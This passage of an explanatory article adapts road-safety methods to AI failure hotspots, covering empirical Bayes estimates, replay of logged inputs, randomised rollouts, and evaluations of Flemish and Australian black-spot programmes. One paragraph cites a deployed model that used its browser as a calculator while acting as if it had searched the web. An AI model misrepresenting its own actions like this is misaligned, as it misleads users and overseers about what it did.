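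Suppose the suspected cause is that customers refer to an order without giving its number. If reviewers find this in 20 of the 50 hotspot transcripts and 8 of the 50 others, the gap is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If they find it in 12 and 9, chance could easily explain the gap. Reviewing fifty transcripts per site gives a stronger comparison than visiting each of two junctions once.

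No published study appears to have run a blinded comparison like this on AI failures. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service system that takes some of the same precautions. An outside model finds suspicious conversations and then, in a separate step, confirms which are failures, so the deployed model never judges its own work. If the evidence is incomplete or the conclusions conflict, the case is reviewed again. These checks make the individual verdicts more reliable, but they don't show whether a suspected cause is less common where the system works well.

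### Replaying a site's inputs

An AI operator can test whether a hotspot is due to chance by replay, which means running a site's logged inputs through the model again to get fresh outputs. This is much like sending last year's traffic through a junction again to see whether the same crashes happen, which road engineers can't do. If a site recorded eight failures in 200 conversations because the model happened to give some bad answers that month, a few thousand new answers will show a lower failure rate.

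The number of runs needed depends on how rare the failures are. At a site with failure rate $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. With a 1% rate, 100 runs will show no failures 37% of the time, and the operator needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) used too few runs for its rarest failures. It scheduled failures at eight rates, and a check after the main run showed that the three rarest had produced none, so its second experiment had to guarantee failures at those rates.

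Estimating a rate takes more runs than seeing one failure. The usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

so measuring a 1% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 runs, and to within a fifth of a point about 9,500.

The operator usually needs to answer an easier question, whether the site is much worse than normal. Suppose similar sites fail 1% of the time and the suspected hotspot may fail 2% of the time. In 1,000 runs, a normal site would average about 10 failures and have less than a 5% chance of reaching 16. A site with a 2% failure rate would reach 16 about 84% of the time. If the operator doesn't know the normal rate and has to replay a matched site as well, it needs about 1,800 runs at each site to detect the difference about as reliably. At rates this low, a person should also check the failures that the grader flags.

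These figures assume a different input for every run. Suppose the 1% rate arises because one request in a hundred always fails. An operator that replays 50 inputs 20 times each also gets 1,000 runs, but there is a 61% chance that none of the 50 is a bad request, in which case the operator will see no failures. If one of them is bad, the site's failure rate will appear to be 2%. It is better to measure a site's rate by replaying many inputs once each. Repeating the same input is useful for finding out whether it fails every time or only occasionally.

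Replay also doesn't remove the effect of chance on which requests a site received. A site may have had an unusually hard set last month, and the model will fail on those requests again however often the operator repeats them. The site will look like a confirmed hotspot, then improve on its own when easier requests arrive. Replaying requests from several months reduces this problem.

An operator can also use replay to test a suspected cause. If unusual date formats seem to cause failures, the operator can rewrite the dates in a few thousand inputs, change nothing else, and run both versions. A clear drop in failures is better evidence than any pattern in the log and could settle many of the cases that Elvik's method would leave open.

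### Where replay can mislead

The replayed conversation has to resemble the original, but logs often lack information that affected the original. The user may have attached a file that the operator didn't keep, or the model may have drawn on a memory of earlier conversations. Long conversations are harder to replay because the user's later messages respond to the model's earlier answers. If a new answer is different, the logged messages after it no longer make sense. Generating only one new answer from the logged messages before it avoids this problem but can miss failures that build up over several turns.

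Tool results also change over time. An agent that looks up an order today may find that the customer has already been refunded, and an agent with access to the live system could issue a second refund. The operator therefore has to supply recorded or simulated results, which may be wrong at the points where the new run departs from the old one.

The model version, hidden instructions and sampling settings must also match those of the live service. Sampling settings control how randomly the model picks its words. At the least random setting, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so a thousand repeats of one input reveal little more than a single run.

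Small mismatches can cause large errors. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave. In one behaviour, the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2. They traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the replay and the live service, and suspect that the main cause was a different sampling set-up, which they have since fixed.

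An operator can check for this by replaying a random sample of the whole log with the same model that produced it. If the overall failure rate doesn't roughly match the recorded one, something in the replay is wrong. Replaying a matched safe site the same way also helps, since some errors will affect both sites equally.

Even a careful test can't show how often a site fails if it only replays conversations that failed. If every request at a site has the same 1% chance of failing, the ten that failed last month will nearly all succeed on replay, and the operator may conclude that someone has fixed the problem. If some requests are much harder than others, the failed ones will be mostly hard, and replaying them will make the site look far worse than it is. Williams and colleagues compared random conversations with prompts that OpenAI had collected because they had caused earlier models to misbehave.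 Among types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, while the collected prompts did so only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

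## Measuring the effect of a repair

Suppose sites A and B both passed these checks and the operator repaired them. In the month after the repairs, failures at A fell from 15 to 9, a drop of 40%, although people used it 20% more. Failures at B fell from 4 to 1, a drop of 75%, with unchanged use. Some of each drop would have happened without the repairs, because the operator picked both sites partly for their high counts. The larger percentage drop at B therefore does not by itself show that its repair was more successful.

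To measure a repair's effect, the operator has to estimate how many failures the site would have had without it, because nobody can observe that number. Evaluation methods differ mainly in how they make this estimate.

### The EB before-and-after study

Road engineers usually start from the EB estimate of the site's expected count before the repair. The Highway Safety Manual's *Safety Effectiveness Evaluation* (2009) sets out the calculation, which reduces to five steps for a single site.

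1. Take the site's EB estimate for the period before the repair, $m$, and the weight that it gave to the baseline prediction, $w$.

2. Use the baseline model to predict the normal count in both periods, and take the ratio:

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{after}}}{\mu_{\text{before}}}$$

3. Multiply the two, which gives the count to expect after the repair date if nobody had repaired anything:

$$E = r\,m$$

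4. Divide the recorded count after the repair, $y_{\text{after}}$, by $E$.
5. Correct that ratio for the uncertainty in $E$:

$$\theta = \frac{y_{\text{after}}/E}{1 + V/E^2}, \qquad V = r^2(1-w)\,m$$

The estimated effect is $\theta - 1$, so a $\theta$ of 0.7 means 30% fewer failures.

The ratio $r$ adjusts for every ordinary reason the count might change, including longer periods, more use and general trends. For site A it is 1.2, assuming that failures rise in proportion to use. A general trend has to be estimated from similar sites that nobody repaired. If their failures fell by 10% relative to use over the same two months, perhaps because requests got easier, $r$ for site A would be 1.2 × 0.9, or 1.08.

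Step 5 lowers the ratio because dividing by an uncertain expected count makes it too high on average. Suppose B's expected count is equally likely to be 0.7 or 1.7, which average 1.2. One recorded failure would then give a ratio of 1.43 or 0.59, which average 1.01, but dividing 1 by the average count of 1.2 gives only 0.83.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded before | 15 | 4 |
| EB estimate before, $m$ | 12.75 | 1.2 |
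| Change in baseline, $r$ | 1.2 | 1 |
| Expected after, without repair, $E$ | 15.3 | 1.2 |
| Recorded after | 9 | 1 |
| Simple change in the count | −40% | −75% |
| Ratio of recorded to expected | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Corrected ratio, $\theta$ | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| EB estimate of the effect | −44% | −29% |

At A, the simple comparison was nearly right by coincidence, because regression to the mean would have lowered the count from 15 to 12.75 and growth in use would have raised it to 15.3. If use had not grown, the same nine failures would have meant an effect of only −33%. At B, most of the apparent improvement was regression to the mean.

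The result also depends on how long differences between sites last. If only 58% of them carry over to the next month, as on the Portuguese roads, A's expected count after the repair is about 11.9 instead of 15.3. Before the correction in step 5, nine failures would then be about 24% below expectation rather than 41%.

The Highway Safety Manual recommends comparing whole years before and after a repair, so that both periods contain the same seasons, and leaving a gap of several months between them for drivers to get used to the change. An AI operator could use whole weeks and leave out the days of the rollout. It should also keep the grader and its instructions the same in both periods, since stricter grading after the repair would make the repair appear to have failed.

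### How little one site can show

The manual's formula for the standard error doesn't work well with counts this small. At site B, its 95% interval would include negative numbers of failures. The gamma distribution behind the EB estimate gives better intervals, if the baseline model is right. With these intervals, the effect could be anywhere from −76% to +40% at site A, and from −98% to an almost sevenfold increase at site B.

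If both repairs had no effect, site A would still have nine or fewer failures about 13% of the time. Site B would have one or none about 67% of the time, so its single failure is almost no evidence that the repair worked.

Even these intervals assume that failures at a site are independent. The Highway Safety Manual advises that one site is not enough to assess the precision of a result. It recommends at least 10 to 20 sites with the same kind of repair, with three to five years of data before the repair and three to five years after.

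To pool sites, the operator adds up $y_{\text{after}}$, $E$ and $V$ across them before steps 4 and 5. Ten sites like A would have 90 failures where 153 were expected. The estimated effect would be −42%, with an interval from −57% to −27%, which is good evidence that the repair works. Ten sites like B would have 10 failures where 12 were expected, which still wouldn't show whether the repair works.

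The manual's example uses invented data for 13 stretches of road that gained a passing lane. They had 122 crashes in the five years before the change and 30 in the two years after, a fall of 39% per year. The EB estimate for those two years without the lanes was 42.9 crashes, and the estimated effect of the lanes is −30.5%. Results varied widely between sites. Three had no crashes after the change, and five had more than expected, one of them by 89%. An engineer who looked at each site separately might have concluded that passing lanes prevent all crashes in some places and are dangerous in others. Even the interval for all 13 sites combined is wide, from a fall of about 3% to one of about 58%.

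Pooling only makes sense for similar repairs. The Federal Highway Administration's *HSIP Evaluation Guide* (2022) warns that one project's result is an unreliable forecast for the next, and describes how Montana groups its projects by type, such as guardrails or rumble strips. An AI operator could pool the results of ten clarified instructions, but not mix them with the results of changes to an agent's permissions. It should choose the groups before seeing the results and include every repaired site, even those that had few failures to begin with, so that the pool doesn't overrepresent successful repairs.

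### Tests with a known answer

*Reliability of Safety Management Methods* (2016), an FHWA guide to evaluating road repairs, uses ten years of simulated crashes with no repairs, so the true effect is zero. The 50 sites with a high crash record had 338 crashes in the first five years and 237 in the next five. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a statistically significant reduction of 30%. The empirical Bayes (EB) method gave a reduction of 1%, well within its margin of error. The guide also compiles evaluations of real roads, in which adjusting for traffic alone gave a larger reduction than EB in 23 of 31 comparisons.

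Elvik constructed a harder test using the same simulated population. Engineers diagnose the 66 sites with at least four accidents and repair 35 of them, all 28 true black spots and seven false ones. The repair removes a quarter of the expected accidents at the true black spots and does nothing at the false ones.

Before the repair, the 35 sites had 183 recorded accidents, but their long-run expected total was 133. The repair lowered the expected total to 105, so its true effect was a 21% reduction.

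| Method | Accidents expected without repair | Accidents after repair | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple before-and-after | 183 | 105 | −43% |
| Untreated black spots as controls | 109 | 105 | −4% |
| Empirical Bayes | 122 | 105 | −14% |
| Truth | 133 | 105 | −21% |

The simple method attributes the whole drop of 78 accidents, from 183 to 105, to the repair, although 50 of them would have disappeared anyway.

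Using the untreated sites as controls underestimates the effect of the repairs. All 31 are false black spots, so their records owe more to luck than those of the treated sites. Without any repair, their accidents fall by 40%, from 151 to 90, while accidents at the treated sites would have fallen by only 27%. Assuming a 40% fall at the treated sites therefore removes nearly all of the real effect from the estimate. An AI operator would make the same mistake by comparing the hotspots it repaired with the flagged sites it had dismissed.

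EB comes closest, but it still misses a third of the effect. Elvik attributes this to the comparison population, which mixes very safe sites with dangerous ones and so pulls the estimates down too far. That is only part of the explanation, because the same formula forecasts 224 accidents for all 66 flagged sites together, and the true figure is 223. Its forecasts are too low for the treated sites and too high for the untreated ones because it doesn't include the diagnosis that engineers used to separate the two groups.

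So the better the diagnosis, the more EB underestimates the repair's effect. Elvik advises choosing a reference group as similar to the treated sites as possible. For example, if engineers repaired sites where customers often leave out the order number, the baseline model should include how often that happens. If there are too few such sites to fit the model, it is better to choose a design that doesn't need one.

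### Randomly assigning traffic

An AI developer can run the old and new versions at the same time and assign each user to one at random. Apart from chance differences, both groups then have the same mix of requests and the same outages and trends. Regression to the mean affects them equally, so the developer can compare their failure rates without a baseline model.

Road authorities can't randomly assign drivers to a repaired or unrepaired version of the same junction, but they could choose at random which junctions to repair. The Highway Safety Manual reports that they rarely do, because they are reluctant to leave the choice to chance. An AI operator has less reason to be reluctant, since it would delay the remaining repairs by only a few weeks. With 20 confirmed hotspots, it could repair ten chosen at random and use the other ten as controls. This would also avoid the error in Elvik's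 example, where the controls were sites that engineers had judged safe.

Random assignment is most useful when failure rates change for reasons other than the repair. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one OpenAI model than between that model and the next. Some of that variation coincided with changes to the model's hidden instructions, which can spoil a before-and-after study. Random assignment is also a better choice than EB when the repair reaches every site at once. If retraining cut failures by 30% everywhere, an EB study would count the fall at the other sites as a general trend, and the estimated effect at site A would shrink from −44% to −21%.

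The drawback is that, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 44% reduction, the developer needs about 64 failures in the old group and 35 in the new one. With traffic split in half, collecting that many would take about eight months at site A and about nine years at site B. EB gets more information from a single month because it also uses the record from before the repair, and because every user gets the new version afterwards.

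The developer should assign whole users to the old or new version, or whole companies if colleagues share files. If the developer assigns individual conversations instead, a person who gets a bad answer from the old version may retry with the new one, which mixes the groups. The margins of error should also allow for several failures coming from one user. If the failure is serious, such as an agent deleting customers' data, the operator shouldn't leave half its users exposed to it just to get a better estimate.

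### Staged release

Developers often release a new version to a small share of users first and then to more. If they choose those users at random, each stage is a small experiment. Employees, volunteers or users in one country may differ from everyone else, so if the release starts with them, a difference in failure rates between early users and the rest may not be due to the repair.

The early stages of a rollout are good for catching disasters, but they usually produce too few failures to measure a repair's effect. With 5% of site A's traffic on the new version, we would expect fewer than one failure a month in that traffic even if the repair did nothing.

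Combining the stages carelessly can also show a large effect where none exists. Suppose a service has 10,000 conversations a week, and the new version handles 10% of them in the first week and 90% in the second. The two versions are equally good, but an outage raises the failure rate from 1% in the first week to 3% in the second.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 failures | 90 of 9,000 | 10 of 1,000 |
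| Week 2 failures | 30 of 1,000 | 270 of 9,000 |
| Both weeks | 120 of 10,000 (1.2%) | 280 of 10,000 (2.8%) |

The new version seems more than twice as bad because most of its traffic came during the outage. The operator should compare the versions within each week before combining the results.

A staged release measures a repair's effect better than empirical Bayes (EB) if the operator chose the users at random and kept each stage going long enough to collect failures. If the release went from 5% of users to everyone in two days, which is common when a fix is urgent, the old and new versions ran side by side too briefly to provide much data for comparison, and EB is the better choice.

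### Replaying both versions

With replay, the operator can generate as many outputs as it can pay for and grade. To measure a repair, the operator draws a random sample of the site's logged inputs, runs each one through the versions from before and after the repair, and has a grader label the outputs without knowing which version produced them. Both versions get the same inputs, so neither gets an easier set.

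Suppose the operator replays 5,000 requests from site A. The old version fails on 43 of them and the new one on 24, including 12 on which both fail. Leaving out the shared failures, 31 requests failed only in the old version and 12 only in the new one, a difference of 19. If the repair had no effect, chance would typically move this difference from zero by about the square root of 31 + 12, or 6.6. The observed difference is nearly three times that, so the 44% reduction is probably real, although its exact size is uncertain. The replay could take an afternoon, compared with eight months for random assignment.

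The sample has to include requests that went well the first time, because a repair can make them fail. It should also leave out the conversations that engineers used to develop the repair. An instruction written to fix forty failed requests will probably do better on those forty than on next month's requests.

Replay is the best choice for quiet sites like B and for any decision that has to come before release. But it measures how the model answers old requests, and Williams and colleagues provide some evidence of how well that predicts live behaviour. In 8 of the 11 cases where a misbehaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, their replay forecast was closer to the new rate than a forecast of no change. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 cases with smaller changes. So replay is more trustworthy for a repair that halves the failures than for one that removes a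 tenth of them.

If the replay set-up had matched the live service, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Running the versions from before and after a repair in the same set-up should cancel some of this error, unless the set-up affects one version more than the other.

Replaying an agent's work also requires realistic tool results. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a second model comparing real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the imitating model had the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to network services. That is encouraging, but simulated sessions can look realistic and still fail at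 a different rate from real ones.

Empirical Bayes (EB) or random assignment is better than replay for repairs that change what users do. A new warning before a refund may prevent mistakes because customers stop and check the amount, but replaying last month's messages won't capture that change in behavior. For a model or instruction change, the operator could replay past messages first, then release the change and use live counts to check whether the improvement carried over.

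### Looking for displacement

A repair can move failures instead of preventing them. Elvik lists accident migration, the tendency of accidents to move from treated black spots to other places, among the factors an evaluation should control for. In an AI system, if a repair makes an agent refuse refund requests in Spanish, customers may file complaints instead, which the agent mishandles in a different way. An instruction that fixes Spanish refunds may cause errors in Italian ones. A repair may also change how the operator's classifier sorts requests, so that the same failures are counted in another category.

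An operator can check whether a repair has moved failures elsewhere by also counting failures at related sites. Before the repair, the operator lists the sites where failures might move, such as those that share the changed instruction, a tool or users with the repaired site. The operator then runs an empirical Bayes before-and-after study on the whole group, using unrelated sites to estimate the trend. If failures at the related sites rise by more than the trend explains, some failures may have moved there from the repaired site.

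The operator shouldn't compare raw counts at the related sites, because regression to the mean can look like displacement. In the simulation in *Reliability of Safety Management Methods*, crashes at the 50 sites with a low crash record rose 22%, from 180 in the first five years to 219 in the second, although no site had been repaired. An analyst who had treated the worst sites and watched their low-crash neighbours would have seen crashes fall at the treated sites and rise at the neighbours, and might well have mistaken this for displacement. The empirical Bayes (EB) estimate of the change at the low-crash sites was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

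Displacement is also harder to detect than the effect of the repair. The repair at A prevented about six failures. Suppose all six moved to five related sites with a combined expected count of 50. The total at those sites would rise to about 56, but a count of 50 typically varies by about seven through chance alone. Pooling ten such repairs would give about 63 displaced failures against an expected count of 500, which is nearly three times the usual chance variation. Uncertainty in the EB estimates would weaken the evidence somewhat, so the operator may need to pool more than ten repairs.

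Random assignment makes this easier because the operator doesn't have to know exactly where the failures went. It can add up each user's failures at the repaired site and all related sites, then compare the totals for the two versions. Including every other site in the log would be safer in principle, but a few displaced failures would be hard to detect among thousands of unrelated ones. The comparison misses failures that move from one user to another, for instance if the new version runs longer and slows down a tool that both groups share.

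Replay can show whether a change has broken related sites, if the operator runs both versions on a random sample from each. It can't show customers giving up on one category and trying another, so the operator should look at exposure as well as failures. If half the customers stop asking for refunds after the repair, the failure count will halve even if the agent is no better, and an EB study that adjusts for use will correctly find no effect on the failure rate. The customers may have gone to a human agent, another category or a competitor, and only the first two moves are likely to appear in the operator's own records.

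## Whether road black-spot programmes reduced accidents

Governments have paid for thousands of black-spot repairs, and many evaluations have reported large falls in accidents afterwards. Regression to the mean distorts many of these results because they came from simple before-and-after comparisons. Elvik (2017) points out that researchers did not fully understand this problem until about 1980, so much of what they believed about road safety by then may have come from studies that ignored it. Better evaluations still find a drop in accidents at repaired sites, but a smaller one. It is less clear whether the repairs prevented those accidents or only moved them to the next junction.

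### Elvik's 1997 review

In 1997 Elvik reviewed 36 before-and-after studies of black-spot repairs, according to *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic* (De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues, 2012). Elvik sorted the studies by which of four other influences they had controlled for: regression to the mean, changes in traffic volume, long-term trends, and accident migration. If a study reported controlling for one of these, Elvik counted it as having done so, even if it didn't explain how.

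| What the studies controlled for | Change in injury accidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −55% |
| Traffic volume | −39% |
| Trend | −27% |
| Regression to the mean | −26% |
| Trend and traffic volume | −33% |
| Trend and regression to the mean | −17% |
| Trend and migration | −2% |
| Trend, regression to the mean and migration | 0% |

Elvik saw this as an example of the Iron Law of Evaluation Studies, which holds that measured benefits shrink as evaluations control for more factors. He called the claim that black-spot repairs effectively prevent accidents "totally unsubstantiated".

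The 55% fall in the first row of the table can't be trusted as a measure of the programmes' effect, because a fall that large can occur without any engineering. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Road Safety Research* (Vogelesang, 1997) quotes a remark by Hauer and Persaud that prayers for road sections with three or more accidents in a year might seem to cut their accidents by 55%, though the match with the figure in the table is a coincidence.

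The zero in the last row is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it probably rests on a handful of studies. The 36 studies are spread over at least eight combinations of controls, an average of four or five per combination. De Pauw and colleagues describe the result in that row as not statistically significant, which is compatible with a modest real effect.

Another problem is that the rows of this table may differ because they contain different studies, of different repairs in different places. Elvik reasons that if the estimated effect changes when studies control for a factor, that factor must have been distorting the results. This argument is sound when someone analyses the same data twice, but here the change could come from other differences between the studies.

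A rough check suggests that they do. If the gap between −55% and −27% is entirely due to trends, the gap between −55% and −26% is entirely due to regression to the mean, and the two distortions multiply, then studies that controlled for both should have found a 20% rise in accidents. They found a 17% fall. The results for traffic volume are also inconsistent, since controlling for it goes with a smaller effect in one comparison (−55% to −39%) and a larger one in another (−27% to −33%). The results of the studies with no controls were probably exaggerated for other reasons too, such as authorities writing up their most successful projects.

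Among the studies behind Elvik's estimate, those that controlled for trend and regression to the mean still found a 17% reduction in accidents. The effect nearly disappears only in the two groups of studies that controlled for accident migration, the most disputed of the four influences.

### The Flemish programme

The Flemish government in Belgium chose its black spots from crash records for 1997 to 1999. To qualify, a location needed at least three injury crashes and a score of at least 15, with one point for each person slightly injured, three for each seriously injured and five for each killed. In total, 809 locations qualified, 99% of them junctions. De Pauw and colleagues evaluated 134 junctions that the government rebuilt between 2004 and 2007.

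The Flemish study dealt with regression to the mean in two ways. First, it left out the crashes of 1997–1999 and started the before period in 2000. Crashes from 2000 onwards had played no part in choosing the sites, so chance variation in those years could not have put a site on the list. Second, it used EB estimates with a baseline model fitted to Flemish black spots, as Elvik would advise, rather than to ordinary junctions.

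To allow for the general trend in crashes, they compared crashes at the rebuilt junctions with those at 211 black spots still awaiting repair, and then with all injury crashes in Flanders. The table gives the results with 99% intervals.

| Comparison | All injury crashes | Crashes with a death or serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| Black spots awaiting repair | −24% (−34% to −13%) | −40% (−60% to −9%) |
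| All of Flanders | −27% (−36% to −16%) | −52% (−68% to −28%) |

The black spots awaiting repair are good controls because the same rule picked them in the same years, but the match isn't perfect. Between 2000 and 2003, before any rebuilding, crashes at the junctions that the government rebuilt first rose by about a fifth relative to those that had to wait. If the government started with junctions where crashes had recently been high by chance, some of the measured effect would be regression to the mean. But the junctions rebuilt first showed no such rise relative to Flanders as a whole, and that comparison gave a slightly larger effect, so regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the result.

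Every type of road user benefited. The number of injured cyclists per site fell by 30% at the rebuilt junctions and rose by 2% at those awaiting repair. The number of injured car occupants fell by 51% and 19% respectively. These figures allow for the trend but have no empirical Bayes correction, and some of the groups are very small. Before the work, for example, each rebuilt site averaged about one injured pedestrian every 14 years.

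De Pauw and colleagues had to leave 160 of the programme's 809 black spots out of their estimates because nobody had recorded when the changes there were made. The government had planned only minor changes at these sites, such as new signal timings or slightly different markings. These probably worked less well than rebuilding a junction.

The benefit also depended on how busy the junction was. Injury crashes fell by 37% where the main road carried fewer than 1,900 vehicles an hour, but by only 14% where it carried 4,000 or more, and the smaller fall could be due to chance. De Pauw and colleagues suspect that this is because the selection rule ignored traffic. A busy junction could reach 15 points on traffic alone, which left less for an engineer to fix, whereas a quiet one could reach it only if something was wrong with the junction. This is the best evidence from a real programme that comparing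 sites with a baseline before choosing them matters. An AI operator that picks its hotspots by raw failure count should expect similarly weak results in its most popular categories.

### The Australian programmes

Australia's federal government spent A$270 million on 3,176 black-spot projects in the three years from mid-1990. The Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics evaluated a sample of 254. Injury crashes at these sites fell more than two and a half times as much as expected from general crash trends. Deaths fell by a third, the number of people hospitalised by two-thirds, and the number needing other medical treatment by half.

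Some comparison with the general trend was essential, because the states were due to introduce a package of road safety laws at the same time. But that comparison doesn't remove regression to the mean. The programme chose places with a history of deaths or serious injuries, and the counts of those outcomes are the most likely to fall without any intervention.

The Bureau estimated that the benefits were 3.9 times the costs, so the projects would have paid for themselves even if only 26% of the measured benefit was real. In Elvik's review, studies that controlled for both trend and regression to the mean found an effect about 63% as large as studies that controlled for trend alone. Scaling the Australian benefits down to 63% would give a ratio of about 2.5. The projects were therefore probably worth their cost even after allowing for regression to the mean, though they would not have been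 if all the prevented accidents had moved to other sites.

A later federal evaluation, which De Pauw and colleagues summarise, had a better design. It covered 1,599 projects approved and completed between 1996–97 and 2002–03, and found reductions of 30% in crashes with deaths or injuries and 26% in crashes with only property damage. The evaluators used each state's total crashes to allow for the trend. To avoid regression to the mean, their "before" figures included only crashes between the application for funding and the start of work. Each application had to be based on earlier crashes, so the crashes in this period couldn't have been the reason for choosing the site.

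This method takes no extra effort. An AI operator could use it by comparing failures after a fix only with those logged between the day it picked the hotspot and the day it released the fix. The problem can still return if people cancel repairs at sites that improve during that period, because the remaining sites would be those that had bad luck during it.

The state of Victoria has run its own programmes since 1979. Corben, Ambrose and Foong (1990), in *Evaluation of Accident Black Spot Treatments*, found that work at junctions cut casualty accidents by 33%. Their summary mentions no correction for regression to the mean, which may help explain why casualty accidents fell by 69% at junctions outside Melbourne but only 30% at those inside. Junctions outside the city probably had fewer accidents each, so chance would have affected their selection more. But the Flemish repairs also worked better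 at quieter junctions, even after correction, so some of the gap may be real.

However, repairs to stretches of road between junctions did not reduce casualty accidents overall. Regression to the mean should make even a useless repair appear to reduce accidents, so either that effect was weak in these data or some repairs made the roads more dangerous.

Monash University's *Evaluation of the 1992-1996 Transport Accident Commission funded accident black spot treatment* covered 559 sites in Victoria's next large programme and estimated a net benefit of A$274 million. Leaving out the seven most expensive sites raised the estimate to A$277 million, so those seven together cost about A$3 million more than they saved. Some types of repair did very well, while others seemed to fail or had been used at too few sites to judge. In 2000 the state began another four-year programme, worth A$240 million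 (Corben 2007). Its evaluators also assessed both individual types of repair and the programme as a whole.

### Roundabouts, signals and smaller changes

A programme-wide average hides large differences between repairs. The table compares the same types of repair across three evaluations. Only the Victorian column has no stated correction for regression to the mean.

| Repair | Victoria, from 1979 | Australia, later federal programme | Flanders |
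|---|---|---|---|
| New roundabout | −81% | −70% | −13% (8 sites), or −28% where it replaced signals (5 sites) |
| New traffic signals | −53% | −51% (daytime) | −35% (9 sites) |
| Changes to existing signals | −33% | | −22% with protected left turns (53 sites), −11% with other changes (15 sites) |
| Better layout at a junction without signals | | | −42% (26 sites) |

Roundabouts performed best in Australia by a wide margin and rather poorly in Flanders, though the Flemish figures come from only 13 junctions. Pooling those junctions gives a reduction in accidents of about 20%, with a 95% interval for the change from −48% to +23%. The interval includes fairly large reductions, but not 70% or 81%.

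Elvik combined 154 estimates from 44 studies of junctions converted to roundabouts, though not all the junctions were black spots. Injury accidents fell by about 40% and fatal accidents by about 65%, while the effect on accidents with only property damage was unclear. There was weak evidence that studies with poor results had gone unpublished, but this had little effect on the averages. An authority planning a roundabout should probably expect injury accidents to fall by about 40%, not 80%. Roundabouts may also make the remaining accidents less severe, since fatal accidents fell more than injury accidents.

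De Pauw and colleagues found differences between types of repair in Flanders, but could not establish that any one type worked better than the others. There was firmer evidence, though still not quite statistically significant, that repairs worked better at junctions that had no signals before the work. Crashes fell by 33% at those junctions and by 21% at junctions that already had signals. This makes sense, because a junction with signals is already tightly controlled, so an engineer has fewer things to improve.

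The repair that prevents the most accidents isn't necessarily the best value. In the early Victorian programme, new roundabouts cut casualty accidents by 81% and returned 7.5 times their cost, while changes to existing signals cut them by 33% but returned 22.1 times their cost. Most of the saving from the signal changes seemed to come from giving drivers who turn across oncoming traffic their own green phase. Regression to the mean probably inflates both ratios, but their order would reverse only if it inflated the ratio for signals much more.

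However, the way evaluators price accidents can reverse this result. In a pilot study of 51 Australian sites, the Bureau calculated benefits once from the average cost of each crash type and once from crash severity.

| Repair | Benefit per dollar, priced by crash type | Benefit per dollar, priced by severity |
|---|---|---|
| New signals | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Changes to existing signals | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| New roundabouts | 4.1 | 2.1 |

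New signals were the worst value for money by one method and the best by the other, although both methods used the same sites and crashes. Small differences in value for money between types of repair therefore deserve little attention.

### Speed cameras

Authorities tend to put speed cameras where people have been hurt, so regression to the mean affects studies of cameras as much as studies of junctions. Published estimates of the cameras' effect vary widely. Most come from simple before-and-after comparisons or from empirical Bayes and similar methods, which depend on a model of how many collisions to expect at each site.

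A team at Imperial College London led by Dan Graham tried to depend less on that model. According to Road Safety GB's *Speed cameras deliver ‘significant reduction in road traffic accidents’*, they compared 771 camera sites in eight areas of England with 4,787 points chosen at random from the same road networks. They used a doubly robust method, which combines a model that predicts how many collisions a site will have with one that predicts how likely the site is to get a camera. The second model lets the analysis give more weight to random points that resemble camera sites. The estimate of the cameras' effect is sound if either model is right.

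The team concluded that cameras significantly reduce collisions. This is useful support for the corrected studies, because EB has no second model to fall back on if the first is wrong. The result could still be wrong if an unrecorded factor affects both where cameras go and how many collisions occur there, since neither model would account for it.

The same method could suit an AI operator that has repaired many hotspots and recorded why it chose them. The operator would need to know what the engineers saw when they decided not to repair each of the other sites.

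### Did the accidents move?

After an authority repairs a black spot, accidents at nearby sites often rise. In the 1980s Boyle and Wright proposed that a real change in drivers' behaviour caused this rise. As Vogelesang explains the idea, drivers who no longer meet an obvious danger become less aware of the need for caution, and have accidents further along the road. This is a form of risk compensation, the theory that people take less care when conditions are safer. Other researchers have fiercely criticised that theory.

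Their opponents thought the rise was a statistical illusion. Fawaz and Mountain (1992) describe their view as being that migration, like regression to the mean, comes from biased selection. The neighbours of a black spot usually had too few accidents to qualify for repair themselves, so their counts tend to rise even without the repair nearby.

An invented example shows how strong the illusion can be. Suppose every junction in a busy district has an expected count of four accidents. The authority repairs those that record six or more, and the repairs have no effect.

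| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired junctions | 6.9 | 4 | −42% |
| Unrepaired neighbours | 3.2 | 4 | +25% |

With three or four neighbours for each repaired junction, the rise would roughly cancel the fall, although no driver had changed behaviour.

Maher added a reason why the usual corrections may not remove the illusion. Neighbouring sites tend to carry similar traffic, so the neighbours of a black spot usually have a higher expected count than the average site. An analyst who corrects the neighbours' counts towards the average for the whole network will underestimate their expected counts, and may mistake some of the later rise for migration. Maher then developed a statistical model that treats the counts at a site and its neighbour together.

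Some direct evidence counts against the behavioural explanation. A reply to Boyle and Wright, *Accident Migration*, separated repairs by whether motorists could see them. If drivers relax because a junction looks safer, a repair they can't see should not push accidents elsewhere, but accidents still appeared to migrate after invisible repairs. This is evidence against risk compensation as the main cause, though it is not decisive, because drivers may respond to a change they can't see, for example by feeling that the car grips the road better. The reply's author agreed with Boyle and Wright that further research would be useful in an area where black spots are further apart.

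In 1995 the Bureau of Transport and Communications Economics still considered it uncertain whether accident migration was real. The statistical explanation seems stronger than the behavioural one, because site selection would produce the pattern even if drivers never changed their behaviour. Some migration may still be real.

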